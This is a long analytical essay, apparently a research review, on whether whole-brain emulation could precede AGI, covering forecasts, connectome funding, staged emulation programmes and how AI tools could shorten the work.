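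0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

The answer ranges from 0.2 days under less generous assumptions to 4 days under more generous ones. The 3% comes partly from a list of 20 major advances in deep learning. Neuroscience clearly contributed to only two of them, the original idea of a neural network in 1958 and the convolutional networks of 1989, which process images. It may have influenced five others. It made no meaningful contribution to the remaining 13, including the transformer design behind today's language models. The 4-day estimate instead assumes a 20% chance each decade of a discovery about the brain that saves AI developers five years.

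These estimates conflict less than they seem to. Benson-Tilsen agrees that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far, and he thinks this is because neuroscientists haven't yet learned much worth taking. An average over past decades can't rule out a large effect from a project close to success. But the memo's figure is probably about right for the next $100 million, most of which would be spent on microscopes, tissue chemistry and tracing software.

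The effect also looks small for a much bigger programme. If it grows in proportion to spending, $10 billion would bring AGI forward by about 80 days, or by roughly a year on the memo's most generous assumptions. Either is minor next to a gap of several decades. Coupling could decide which arrives first only if AI had stalled and the idea it needed came from the emulation project.

### A copy has to match, but a design only has to work

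AI developers can try any design and drop it if the results are poor, while emulation builders have to reproduce what evolution produced. Brains had to be made of living cells and run on a limited supply of energy, and much of what they do is keep a body running. Byrnes thinks a lot of the brain's size and complexity won't be needed in an AGI's source code.

Partial success is also much more useful in AI than in brain emulation. Language models were useful enough to sell while they were still unreliable, and the sales helped pay for better ones. An unreliable emulation may have no paying users. Benson-Tilsen suggests imagining a human mind with certain cell types, circuits or brain regions deleted. Some deletions would do little harm, but many would be crippling. Emulation builders start with none of these parts and have to get nearly all of them right.

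Brain emulations are also harder to test than AI models. Developers can run a new AI model on thousands of test questions as soon as they have trained it, and use the scores to choose the next change. Emulation researchers may wait weeks or months for a result, and often can't tell from a failed test what to change.

But emulation has one advantage, which is that it copies something known to work. A sufficiently accurate copy of a person's brain must be generally intelligent, whereas a search through new designs might never produce general intelligence. This was a strong reason to bet on emulation when each AI program could do only one narrow task. It is weaker now that a single model can write software, solve mathematical problems and hold a conversation, but it still carries some weight for people who, like Byrnes, expect language models to level off.

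A generic emulation also needs a less exact match. Billions of people have differently wired brains, and nearly all of them can learn a job, so the emulation only has to fall somewhere within the range of working human brains. That would give builders some room for error in the wiring, but less in the rules by which neurons respond and change.

### What strategists now expect

Byrnes distinguishes three views on whether emulation could arrive before AGI: that it is likely by default, that it is possible with advocacy and targeted funding, and that it is very unlikely even with them.

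Hanson is the best-known person who still thinks brain emulation is likely to arrive first by default. He is an exception to the 2026 memo's claim that everyone who has thought about the subject expects AGI first.

Dalrymple comes closest to the view that a push could make brain emulation arrive first, but he has stopped pursuing the plan he described in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*. Salamon left the question open in 2011. Foresight Institute's condition that AGI must not be extremely close looks harder to meet now than in 2023.

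Byrnes chose "very unlikely even with a push". He later softened this slightly, saying he was pretty pessimistic about even a moonshot-level effort but wouldn't call it hopeless. Benson-Tilsen thinks a true emulation would be extremely helpful, but any one research programme would probably stop short of it. He can imagine supporting a crash project in special circumstances, for example if a company such as Flourish had already found the brain's algorithms but hadn't yet turned them into a dangerous AI. The memo's writer expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. He accepts that emulation could arrive much earlier if it received the hundreds of billions of dollars now going to AI, but doubts that anyone will spend that much on it before AGI.

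Some of these people would have preferred a different answer. Byrnes writes that he wants to believe in an upload that nobody has to understand, because then nobody could take it apart to make a more dangerous AI. Schons writes that "the velocity of AI development" has made him less certain of an earlier assumption about the value of emulation. He now emphasises other uses, such as studying how nature solves computational problems and trying experiments on a model before performing them on living subjects.

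The people closest to the laboratory work aren't necessarily more hopeful that emulation will come first. A software engineer in the Princeton group that helped map the adult fly brain commented on one of Byrnes's essays that AGI would almost certainly arrive well before emulation. The engineer said a whole mouse connectome might take about a decade, which was a somewhat optimistic estimate.

### Emulation as a hedge against an AI slowdown

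The best case for continuing to work on emulation assumes that AI progress will slow down. *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) starts from a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that AGI would probably arrive this decade or else take much longer.

Aschenbrenner measures progress in effective compute, which combines the computing used to train a model with gains in software efficiency. He estimated that effective compute would grow about ten-billionfold over the decade. Much of that growth comes from changes that can happen only once. Companies have gone from spending a million dollars on a model to planning computer clusters that cost $100 billion or even $1 trillion, and there isn't enough money in the economy to repeat that increase. The large gains from designing chips specifically for AI will also run out, and research will stop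 accelerating once most of the available talent is working on AI. He therefore expected a "slow slog" from the early 2030s if nobody had built AGI by then.

Koene thinks people have paid too little attention to that second possibility. If a trillion-dollar cluster isn't enough for AGI, an even larger one would probably cost more than hiring human researchers to do the same work. Progress would then depend on new ideas, some of which might have to come from studying the brain. He recommends studying whole brains because human intelligence may depend on several algorithms working together, which a study of one region would miss. He also wants to model real circuits from detailed scans, so that researchers can follow a thought from beginning to end instead of relying on correlations.

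Koene's argument is reasonable as a case about research funding, but it gives much less support to people who want emulation to come first. He proposes a hedge against the failure of one route to AGI, and the benefit he describes is better ideas for building AGI. If the brain supplies the missing ideas, Byrnes's argument suggests that AI developers will use them before anyone completes an emulation. Emulation would come first only if AI stalled for decades and the brain turned out to be easier to copy than to learn from.

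There was little sign of a slowdown by late 2026. In an October review of forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd revisits his March 2025 claim that four sources of improvement would keep working until 2028: larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning, more computing time for each answer, and software that lets models act as agents. All four had kept working. But Aschenbrenner's slowdown isn't due until the early 2030s, so it is too early to say whether Koene's hedge will be needed.

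### How the answer depends on the AGI forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey of AI experts and of "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. In results published in June 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. If it did, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about

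0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

which leaves a 60% chance that there will be no AGI by then. This is only approximate, because it combines the medians of two separate answers.

Metaculus forecasters give a much earlier date. In July 2026, their median for the first general AI system was October 2032. A median doesn't show how likely they think later dates are, so extending their forecast to later decades requires an assumption. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives, the chance that there is still no AGI halves about every 6.2 years.

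| Start of year | Chance of no AGI yet, expert panel | Chance of no AGI yet, extrapolated from Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 80% | 25% |
| 2050 | 60% | 7% |
| 2065 | 40% | 1% |

The Metaculus column probably falls too fast, since some of those forecasters will think that AGI could take many decades. Even so, the two forecasts imply very different odds for emulation. If a useful emulation were certain to arrive at the start of 2065, it would have about a 40% chance of arriving before AGI on the panel's figures and almost no chance on Metaculus's.

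The date of emulation is uncertain too. Sandberg's 2014 model gives a spread of dates, and each can be weighted by the chance that AGI hasn't arrived by then. The chance that emulation comes first is then a little over 40% on the panel's figures and about 4% on the extrapolated Metaculus ones, not far from the 1.3% that Metaculus forecasters gave it directly.

The 40% figure is on the high side for emulation. It leaves out the fifth of Sandberg's runs that never produced an emulation, and his model wasn't specifically about an emulation that could learn. It was also calculated as if the two dates were unrelated. If AI stalled for decades, emulation researchers would have worse software for tracing neurons and fitting models, so their date would probably slip as well.

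The panel's definition of AGI also makes the race look closer than it is, because it holds AI to a much stricter standard than emulation, which only has to be useful. The AI must outperform the 90th percentile of human professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI could transform the world and still fall short of this in a few occupations. The first emulation would almost certainly fail the same test on cost alone.

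Panellists forecast the chance that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, rather than forecasting AGI directly. People may disagree for years about whether a system qualifies as AGI, so this wording could push the dates later. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had criticised how it presented an earlier question of this type, and the institute corrected its report.

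The panel is cautious on other questions as well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the warnings from heads of AI companies about imminent superintelligence. The panel may be more sober than people with a product to sell, or it may be too slow to accept what is happening.

The Forecasting Research Institute's own evidence points towards the second explanation. In late 2025, it asked panellists how well the best AI would do on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating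 progress, and noted that experts and superforecasters had made the same mistake on three earlier benchmarks.

A reader pointed out that the test set in that example was small, with only 15 problems. GPT-5.2's improvement was still real. It solved five of them, whereas earlier models had solved three between them and none had solved more than one.

The time-horizon forecasts already look just as inaccurate. In April and May 2026, panellists predicted the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, and Mythos came within 20 minutes of that before the survey closed. The median expert forecast for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, but if the horizon doubled only once a year from the Mythos result, it would pass eight hours in 2027.

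Todd found the same pattern across a wider set of forecasts. Over 18 months, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Expecting their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

Superforecasters have not been clearly more accurate than experts, so past accuracy doesn't settle which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 with what had happened by mid-2025. On 38 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

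The panel's known errors about AI are mostly underestimates of progress, which makes 2050 look late. Among members who answered in both 2025 and 2026, experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040, with superforecasters moving about twice as far. This doesn't prove that AGI will arrive in the early 2030s. Raising a benchmark score is much easier than getting an AI to perform well in every office job, so a panel could underestimate the first and still be right about the second. Even so, emulation is unlikely to arrive first without some intervention, and the 40% estimate is better treated as an upper bound.

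## What more money could buy

Emulation research gets very little money, though published figures for the amount differ. Zanichelli and colleagues put worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year, averaged over the past 20 years. The world spends roughly $30 billion a year on all neuroscience, but most of that pays for research on disease, which the $0.5 billion leaves out. Schons gives $8 billion over the past ten years for basic work, or $0.8 billion a year. If both averages are right, spending was only about $0.2 billion a year in the decade before. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* repeats the $0.5 billion figure but adds in a footnote that $2 billion to $4 billion may be more reasonable, depending on what counts.

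Only a small fraction of this goes to emulation itself. The memo's estimate of low tens of millions of dollars a year may be a little low. If the field has close to 500 people and each costs $150,000 a year, their salaries and overheads alone would come to $75 million. But many of them probably work on emulation part-time or are funded by grants for other work. Zanichelli and colleagues count no more than about 5,000 people even when they include everyone in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software.

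### Who pays now

Most of the relevant money pays for mapping brains. The largest public effort is BRAIN CONNECTS, a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) programme that aims to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. It is part of the NIH's BRAIN Initiative, whose funding fell in the 2025 fiscal year. In *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*, the initiative still lists BRAIN CONNECTS among the large projects it wants to sustain. But the NIH awarded 37% fewer neuroscience-related grants in 2025 than in past years, according to The Transmitter's *Funding and policy* page.

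The NIH BRAIN Initiative's ten-year plan, *Inventing the Future* (2025), is also less ambitious about mapping than the 2028 target suggests. Its main goals are treatments, a shared store of data, and brain-inspired technology, and they don't include a whole mouse connectome. The initiative's archives now hold nearly 12 petabytes. Wellcome estimates that images of one mouse brain would take up 500 petabytes, about 40 times as much.

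Nobody has overall responsibility for funding a connectome. David Markowitz, who managed the US intelligence research programme behind the MICrONS mouse sample, writes in The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models* that the first map of a whole adult fly brain almost didn't happen, because it depended on three funders' interests coinciding by chance. The Janelia research campus imaged the brain, his own agency paid for tracing tools, and the NIH supported the analysis.

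Harvard, Janelia and Google's project to both record and map a single zebrafish larva's brain has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Getting one good animal took hundreds of attempts, and Schons expects later ones to be much cheaper. E11 Bio, a focused research organisation, is working on proofreading, the largest cost in Wellcome's estimate. A focused research organisation is a nonprofit that hires a full-time team to build one thing within a fixed period and then winds down.

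Some of the newest money is going elsewhere. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the fly map, now has a $19 million project, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). He plans to run smaller comparative scans for researchers without access to the equipment instead of attempting another "Mount Everest" connectome. These scans should help biology broadly, but they won't produce a map of a whole mouse brain. According to The Transmitter's *Funding and policy* page, Stanford has an initiative to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, though a digital twin need not be an emulation.

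Private investors have put in small sums by comparison. Eon Systems raised $3.5 million in a seed round led by Protocol Labs, according to Untapped Ventures, one of the investors. Schons's budget for the mouse emulation that Eon has promised is nearly 300 times that amount. Untapped's announcement also refers to a completed map of a mouse brain with about 75 million neurons, but no such map exists. Untapped probably meant the one cubic millimetre of mouse brain that MICrONS mapped.

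In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose a much bigger project, in which the US Congress would spend $150 million over five years on five mammal connectomes: a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. They chose these animals for their contrasting social behaviour. About $50 million would buy equipment, and $100 million would cover staff, supplies and computing. The team would publish a ten cubic millimetre sample after one year and a complete male mouse connectome after two.

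That schedule depends on microscopes much faster than the ones used for LICONN. At LICONN's published speed, one microscope would need about 385 years to image a mouse brain. The whole equipment budget would buy about 165 such microscopes at $300,000 each, and together they would take more than two years per brain. At ExA-SPIM's speed, one microscope would need only seven years, so the plan becomes reasonable if someone can match that speed with sharper optics. Payne runs E11 Bio and Marblestone cofounded the organisation that launched it, so they know the technology well but also have an interest in the method they recommend.

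For people who want emulation to arrive first, the purpose of new money matters as much as the amount. Marblestone and Payne want to map the brain's reward circuits so that AI developers can borrow from them. Markowitz proposes a private institute with at least $1 billion that would support itself partly by selling more capable AI. The NIH plan has a section on brain-like AI, and the $500 million company Flourish is looking for the brain's algorithms. Emulation researchers could use many of the same maps and tools, but much more funding of this kind could speed up AI at least as much as emulation.

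### What money can and cannot speed up

A bigger budget helps most with repeated tasks that can be done in parallel, and least when researchers need to see one result before they can choose the next experiment.

| Step | What more money does | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | Four times as many microscopes finish in a quarter of the time | Several weeks of tissue chemistry |
| Building 16,000 microscopes | 2,000 assembly workers take three months, 500 take a year | The supply of cameras, lasers and precision stages |
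| Preparing tissue | More technicians process more blocks at once | Four or five days for each block, plus training |
| Storing images | Buys as much space as the scan needs | Almost nothing |
| Measuring update rules | More incubators and microscopes run more tests at once | One to three months for neurons to mature |
| Testing on mice | Several versions can run side by side | Weeks to months for each round |
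| Finding missing biology | More teams can look in more places | Nobody knows what is missing |

The imaging and storage figures come mainly from the memo's AI-drafted appendices, at least one of which contains a large error. The appendix on laboratory work estimates that expanded tissue would occupy 25 to 30 cubic metres at any one time, enough to fill 10 to 20 rooms with racks. But it treats an expanded one-millimetre block as 16 centimetres across instead of 16 millimetres, so the correct volume is about 27 litres. Containers and machines would still take up a lot of room, but laboratory space is unlikely to limit the scan.

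The appendices are probably too optimistic about tracing neurons. Their estimate for segmenting a whole human brain is 30 to 300 years of work by a single H100 chip, at a cost of at most about $5 million. E11 Bio's version of the Wellcome estimate includes $800 million for aligning and segmenting a mouse brain alone. The methods differ, and the lower figure excludes alignment, but a project that budgeted $5 million could end up needing much more. Extra money could still solve the problem, because thousands of chips can segment different pieces at once.

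Money can also shorten the search for mistakes. Suppose a mouse emulation fails and its builders can think of ten possible reasons, each of which would take three months to test. Testing them in turn could take two and a half years, while ten teams could test them all in three months. But if the true reason is not on the list, perhaps because it involves a process nobody has thought to measure, the extra teams may only rule out the wrong explanations sooner.

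A shortage of trained people also limits what money can buy. Handling the tissue for a one-year human scan would take 1,000 to 2,000 staff, at least twice as many people as now work on emulation. Much of the knowledge is practical, and Schons says it takes years or decades of hands-on work to acquire. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that the field couldn't put $1 billion to use quickly, because hiring, training and building laboratories take years, and that extra money would have basically no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away. That seems right for a human emulation, although a few years of good funding could still show whether one is possible with current methods.

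### A programme in three stages

Schons would spend about $100 million on emulating small animals' brains, then $1 billion on a mouse's and tens of billions on a human's, moving to each stage only if the previous one succeeds. A long programme risks spending most of its money on the wrong data, and starting with small animals is a cheap way to learn which data are needed.

The $100 million would fund work on insects or young fish with fewer than a million neurons. It would combine separate laboratory techniques into a production line that records an animal's brain activity and then scans the same brain. Zanichelli and colleagues list smaller projects that would fit into this work. For $1 million or more, a laboratory might label about 100 kinds of molecule in brain tissue. For $10 million or more, a team could record and scan 5 to 20 individual insects to see how much they differ.

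With many matched sets of data, researchers could remove one kind of information at a time and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. The results would affect the cost of all later work. For example, if a model that uses 36 labelled proteins does no better than one that uses four, the human scan needs one pass under the microscope instead of six to nine.

Funders would then have to decide whether to pay for a mouse emulation. They should first want to see a model of a smaller animal, built only from structure and molecules, that predicts the activity of neurons it wasn't fitted to, because the mouse project would depend on such predictions. The small animals' models should also learn over days as the real animals do. If they can't, another $100 million would be better spent on flies and fish than $1 billion on a mouse emulation that will probably fail for the same reason.

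The mouse project would begin with a connectome, then add enough recordings and molecular data to build a model. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that a budget of $1 billion or more could also cover mapping parts of a human brain. This would test whether the stains and tracing software work as well on human tissue before anyone commits to mapping the whole brain.

The decision to scan a human brain should depend on stricter tests. The mouse emulation would have to learn for weeks without its behaviour drifting, and the same procedure should work on a second mouse without changes. The memo suggests that a cautious project might also test other species, such as monkeys. This would take time and money, but a monkey would be a much closer rehearsal for a human brain than a mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues think the human project would need a coalition of governments, philanthropists and companies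 on the scale of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and they don't expect one for about a decade or more.

Schons would put much of this work in a dedicated facility, a "Brain Fab", that houses imaging, brain recording, animals and computing together. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a prototype would cost in the range of $100 million, and a full version with robots and advanced scanners $1 billion or more. At present, one group may record an animal's brain, another scan it and a third build the model, so it can take years to learn that the scan missed something. Researchers at a single facility could change a stain, scan another fly and see fairly soon whether the model improved.

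Building the full version early would be risky, because a factory designed for expansion microscopy would lose much of its value if X-ray imaging turned out to be better, or if the model needed data on molecules that the factory's chemistry couldn't preserve. The prototype is the better purchase until the small-animal work has shown what a scan must capture. Building it would also train some of the staff that the larger projects will need.

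### The Human Genome Project and the Human Brain Project

Supporters of a large programme often point to the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 and finished in 2003. Schons puts the investment at $8 billion and cites an estimate that the economic return was 140 times as large. Such estimates include much later activity that others also paid for, so the true return was probably lower. But the project achieved its goal, and human DNA became far cheaper to read.

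Marblestone and Payne attribute this to organisation rather than a sudden gain in insight. Biologists, they argue, joined a consortium that had clear milestones and bought sequencing machines on an industrial scale. This is true, but the consortium also began with a method that worked. Laboratories could already read short stretches of DNA, and the main task was to do it billions of times, more cheaply, and put the pieces in order. A stretch read in one laboratory could be checked in another, so everyone could tell how much work was left.

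Europe's Human Brain Project had no such method. It began in 2013 with roughly €1 billion to spend over a decade, and its goals were related to those of the Blue Brain Project, which had set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain. Schons says this work produced useful tools and data, but several of the original goals proved harder than expected. Blue Brain's published models of parts of the rat brain contain up to 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of the total. Nobody had a rodent connectome or a full set of update rules, and a bigger computer couldn't supply them. Many neuroscientists also criticised how the Human Brain Project was run, so the missing data and rules may not be the only reason the goals proved so hard.

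Mapping a brain is now a lot like sequencing a genome was in 1990. The methods work on small samples, the price per neuron is falling, and anyone can check a traced neuron against the images. Working out the update rules is more like what the Human Brain Project attempted, because nobody knows which measurements would be enough. A funder could therefore set price and volume targets for mapping and pay for large equipment once a team meets them. For the update rules, it would do better to fund many competing experiments and expect most to fail. Markowitz suggests spending about $100 million on each of several such problems, including a programme to map neurons and glia that could help explain how synapses change.

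### How many years a larger budget could save

Schons's costs and dates imply how much money each part of his programme would need per year. The table uses assumed values of $25 million a year for current emulation funding and $30 billion for the cost of a human emulation. The three to eight years for small brains is Schons's own figure, and the other durations are rough estimates based on his dates.

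| Project | Total cost | Duration | Cost per year | Compared with present spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or fish | $100 million | 3 to 8 years | $12 million to $33 million | About the same |
| Mouse | $1 billion | 5 to 10 years | $100 million to $200 million | 4 to 8 times |
| Human | $30 billion | 10 to 15 years | $2 billion to $3 billion | 80 to 120 times |

The small-animal work would cost about as much per year as the field already spends, but that money is spread over many laboratories with different aims. A tenfold increase, to $250 million a year, could pay for the small animals and then a mouse, but the human project would take 120 years at that rate.

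The human project needs roughly a hundredfold increase in funding just to meet Schons's optimistic date in the late 2040s, so an increase of that size would mainly make the date achievable rather than bring it forward. If costs are ten times higher than estimated, which Schons thinks could easily happen, a human emulation would cost $300 billion, about as much as the Apollo programme in today's money.

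Nobody has measured how much of the expected delay comes from lack of money, so any estimate of the years saved is a judgement. A tenfold budget starting now might bring a useful human emulation forward by about five years, mostly because researchers would learn sooner what a scan has to capture. Good results from a fly or a mouse might also persuade larger funders to join earlier. A sustained hundredfold budget might save 10 to 20 years, which would move the central guess from the 2060s or 2070s to around 2050 or a little later. If the update rules depend on undiscovered biology, either budget could save almost no time.

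Spending the hundredfold budget immediately would waste much of it. The small-animal work would still take at least three years, and until it finished, nobody would know which microscopes and labels to buy for a human brain. A sensible budget would start at perhaps two to four times present spending and increase only after a successful test. An emulation before 2040 looks very unlikely on this schedule.

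Money may become easier to find. *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* cites an essay predicting that high company valuations and stock market listings will bring $37 billion to $100 billion a year into American philanthropy. A hundredfold increase in emulation funding would use 2.5% to 7% of that. But philanthropists have many other causes to fund, and a human emulation would need this support for more than a decade.

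If AGI arrived first, money spent beforehand might save very little time. The memo considers a case where AGI is ten years away and the field spends $600 million before then. It estimates that this work would shorten the wait for emulation after AGI, otherwise a year or more, by only two months. A $100 million donation would account for about nine days of that, and a $1 billion donation would save about two weeks. The memo argues that advanced AI would quickly redo or replace most of the earlier research, and that the update rules would be the slowest step anyway.

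Those figures are guesses, and they may undervalue the small-animal work. According to the memo, each failed test on a mouse would delay the work by weeks to months. Knowing in advance which molecules to label could prevent at least one failure, which alone would save more than nine days.

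## What AI tools can speed up before AGI

Money buys more of what a project can already do, such as imaging or testing. AI tools could also take over work that too few people are trained for and shorten the time researchers spend deciding what to try next. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, Dalrymple ranked the tasks in an emulation project from the easiest to automate to the hardest:

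1. analysing the images from a scan
2. modelling the brain's activity from its wiring
3. steering the microscope towards the places where it will learn most
4. engineering the microscopes and the machines that cut and prepare tissue
5. planning the manufacture of the microscopes, and managing breakdowns and repairs

He considered the first task already under way, since deep learning began to speed up tracing substantially in 2017. A task that is hard to automate doesn't necessarily delay the project, because a rich project could hire people to do some of the work. It could hire people to build and repair microscopes, but it couldn't hire enough to proofread the tracing of a human brain. AI is therefore most needed for tracing, which is also where it has made the most progress.

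### Tracing neurons

PATHFINDER's developers have improved it since its release in 2025 by training it on artificial neurons. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) describes a generator called MoGen, which learned from 1,795 mouse axons to turn a random cloud of points into a realistic piece of a neuron. Experts couldn't tell the artificial pieces from real ones. When artificial neurons made up 10% of PATHFINDER's training data, it made 4.4% fewer errors. The team calculates that this would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a whole mouse brain.

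If 4.4% of the errors take 157 person-years to correct, all of them would take about 3,600. That is close to the 7.4 million person-hours (3,700 person-years) implied by PATHFINDER's speed, though both figures are based on Google's own tests.

The software that Huang and colleagues used on the male fly map did the equivalent of four person-years of proofreading, while people spent 44 person-years on it. *Probe-EM* (2026) describes a method that follows neurons without task-specific training and cuts manual proofreading time by a third. In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) released more than 716,000 expert proofreading decisions on mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue, which anyone can use to train better software.

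A human brain would require ten thousand proofreaders, each working another 180 times as fast, and none of these gains is close to that. But PATHFINDER's gain may have been as large as 84-fold, and Schons reports that many experts expect to solve proofreading in the near term. Proofreading is the task in the project that AI is most likely to finish well before AGI.

### Modelling activity

Dalrymple ranked modelling second because it is a mathematical problem, although he thought it needed more built-in structure than deep learning usually offers. Researchers can try new models on a computer and score them immediately on a public benchmark such as ZAPBench, so AI could help them search many designs quickly.

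Jain and Lichtman go further and argue that AI will drive much of the next progress in understanding the brain. Evolution has left nervous systems full of odd adjustments that people struggle to explain simply. Jain and Lichtman would therefore judge understanding by whether a model can simulate a circuit's activity, predict what happens when someone silences a neuron or cuts a connection, and generate artificial wiring that is hard to distinguish from the real thing. MoGen does a small part of the last task, since it generates pieces of single neurons but not the connections between them.

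Lichtman and Jain, who leads Google's connectomics team, also propose using AI to estimate the synaptic strengths and firing properties that a wiring diagram leaves out. Researchers would record some of the neurons in a piece of tissue, map all of its wiring, and train a model to find the values that best reproduce the recordings. They would learn more from each recording, but they would still have to make the recordings, and more than one set of values might fit them. Lichtman and Jain make a good case that AI will be useful here, but they don't estimate how many years it would save.

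AI will probably help less with the update rules, because the experiments are slow. It could choose the most informative experiments, but it couldn't make the neurons mature faster. Simulating the molecules in a synapse would avoid the wait, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* suggests that AI could greatly reduce the computing power such simulations need. If it did, progress on the slowest part of the biology would depend partly on computing power.

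### Microscopes, factories and repairs

A microscope controlled by software could save time by scanning each section quickly, then slowly rescanning only the places where the software finds that tracing is uncertain. If the quick pass took a tenth of the usual time and a tenth of the tissue needed rescanning, the scan would take a fifth as long. This would speed up the project as much as using five times as many microscopes.

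Engineering is harder to automate because a design has to work as a physical machine. AI could help design the sharper lens that the fast expansion scan needs, but engineers would still have to build it, test it on expanded tissue and fix its faults. Robots could handle the tissue, though they might not save money. The memo's crude estimate for the robots is billions of dollars, whereas the staff for a one-year scan would cost at most about $300 million. The main benefit of robots would be that the project could grow without training thousands of technicians.

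Manufacturing comes last on the list because, according to Dalrymple, automating it requires something close to a superintelligence that can maintain a fleet of robots without human help. For repairs alone, technicians would have to fix about 44 microscopes a day if each of 16,000 broke down once a year.

However, a project doesn't need to automate its factories fully, and prices tend to fall as manufacturers gain experience. One participant in the discussion assumed that the price of a microscope would drop by a fifth each time total production doubled. At that rate, the five doublings from 500 microscopes to 16,000 would cut the price by about two-thirds without any help from AI.

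### Finding out what a model is missing

Sandberg thought the hardest task to automate was finding out what is missing when a simulation disagrees with living tissue, a task that isn't on Dalrymple's list. AI assistants could check the simulator, the scan and the recording for errors at the same time. If they found none, the researchers would have to work out what kind of biology the model left out and how to measure it. Sandberg said this takes a deep understanding of the field and good judgement about which research to pursue.

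He worried that a project might keep adjusting its parameters until a wrong model fitted the data. Faster AI could make this worse by finding such fits more quickly.

Another participant replied that automating everything else would still help. If researchers now face the hard question a few times a week, they might face it a few times a day once AI does the routine work. This argument is good where experiments are quick, but weaker for research on learning, where each new test may have to wait for another batch of neurons to mature.

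Sandberg also suggested a way to practise entirely on computers, which he called a "neural pretty printer". Researchers would start with an artificial network whose function they know, convert it into realistic model neurons, and fold those into a three-dimensional piece of simulated tissue. They would then make a fake scan of the tissue and check whether their software could recover the original function.

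AI could run thousands of these tests and find many faults in the software. But the simulated tissue contains only the biology its designers put into it, so it can't reveal a process nobody has thought of. AI has become much better at research since Sandberg made these points in 2023, and it may now suggest good explanations for a failed model, but somebody still has to test those explanations on real tissue.

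### How much time a partial speed-up saves

A sustained hundredfold increase in funding might bring a useful emulation to around 2050, about 25 years from now. If AI tools speed up only part of the remaining work, the time left is

time left = T × ((1 − p) + p/s)

where T is the time the work would otherwise take, p is the share of that time the tools can accelerate, and s is the factor by which they accelerate it. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If the tools make 60% of a 25-year programme ten times as fast, the result is

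25 × (0.4 + 0.6/10) = 11.5 years

The other 40% still takes ten years, so no value of s can bring the total below ten.

| Share of the 25 years accelerated | Three times as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 18.3 years | 16 years | 15 years |
| 60% | 15 years | 11.5 years | 10 years |
| 80% | 11.7 years | 7 years | 5 years |
| 95% | 9.2 years | 3.6 years | 1.3 years |

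Once tools make work ten times as fast, extending them to more of the work saves more time than making them faster. Raising their share from 60% to 80% of the work saves another 4.5 years, whereas making the original 60% instant saves only 1.5.

Wellcome estimated in 2023 that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years, including about five for imaging. If tracing and proofreading filled the other 12 years, doing them 84 times as fast would reduce that time to less than two months. The whole project would still take just over five years, making it only about 3.3 times as fast. Proofreading made up most of the estimated cost, so AI would reduce the budget by much more than it reduced the schedule.

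Schons makes a similar point about the whole programme. He expects AI to provide "extraordinary acceleration in some places" but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. Much of the work is handling tissue, and chemistry and physics limit its pace. New findings could also add work, for example if a model turned out to need hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few.

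His doubt is well founded for speed, but gains in reliability do multiply. Suppose a scan and its model require 30 steps in a row, and each step works 95% of the time. The chance that all 30 work is

0.95<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.21

so a team that had to start again after every failure would need nearly five attempts on average. If AI helped to raise the reliability of each step to 99%, the chance would be 74%, and the team would usually succeed on the first or second attempt. Real teams can often repeat a single step, so the benefit would be smaller than this. The tools would also have to improve nearly every step, including the laboratory work that is hardest to automate.

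### The schedule if AGI already existed

The memo estimates that emulation would take about a year or more after AGI. This assumes that AI would make tracing and proofreading almost free and design the experiments extremely well, so only the physical work would remain.

| Step | Months | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the neurons' rules | 3 to 12 | Two to four batches of neurons, each of which takes one to three months to mature |
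| Testing on mice | 2 to 4 | Scanning and emulating at least one mouse, then correcting mistakes |
| Scanning a human brain | 2 to 4 | Tissue chemistry and the number of microscopes |
| All three in sequence | 7 to 20 | |

The steps mostly have to happen in this order. A mouse emulation is a poor test until researchers have at least a first version of the rules, and the human scan has to wait for the mouse tests. The shortest schedule for the rules needs only two batches of neurons because simulations replace most of the experiments.

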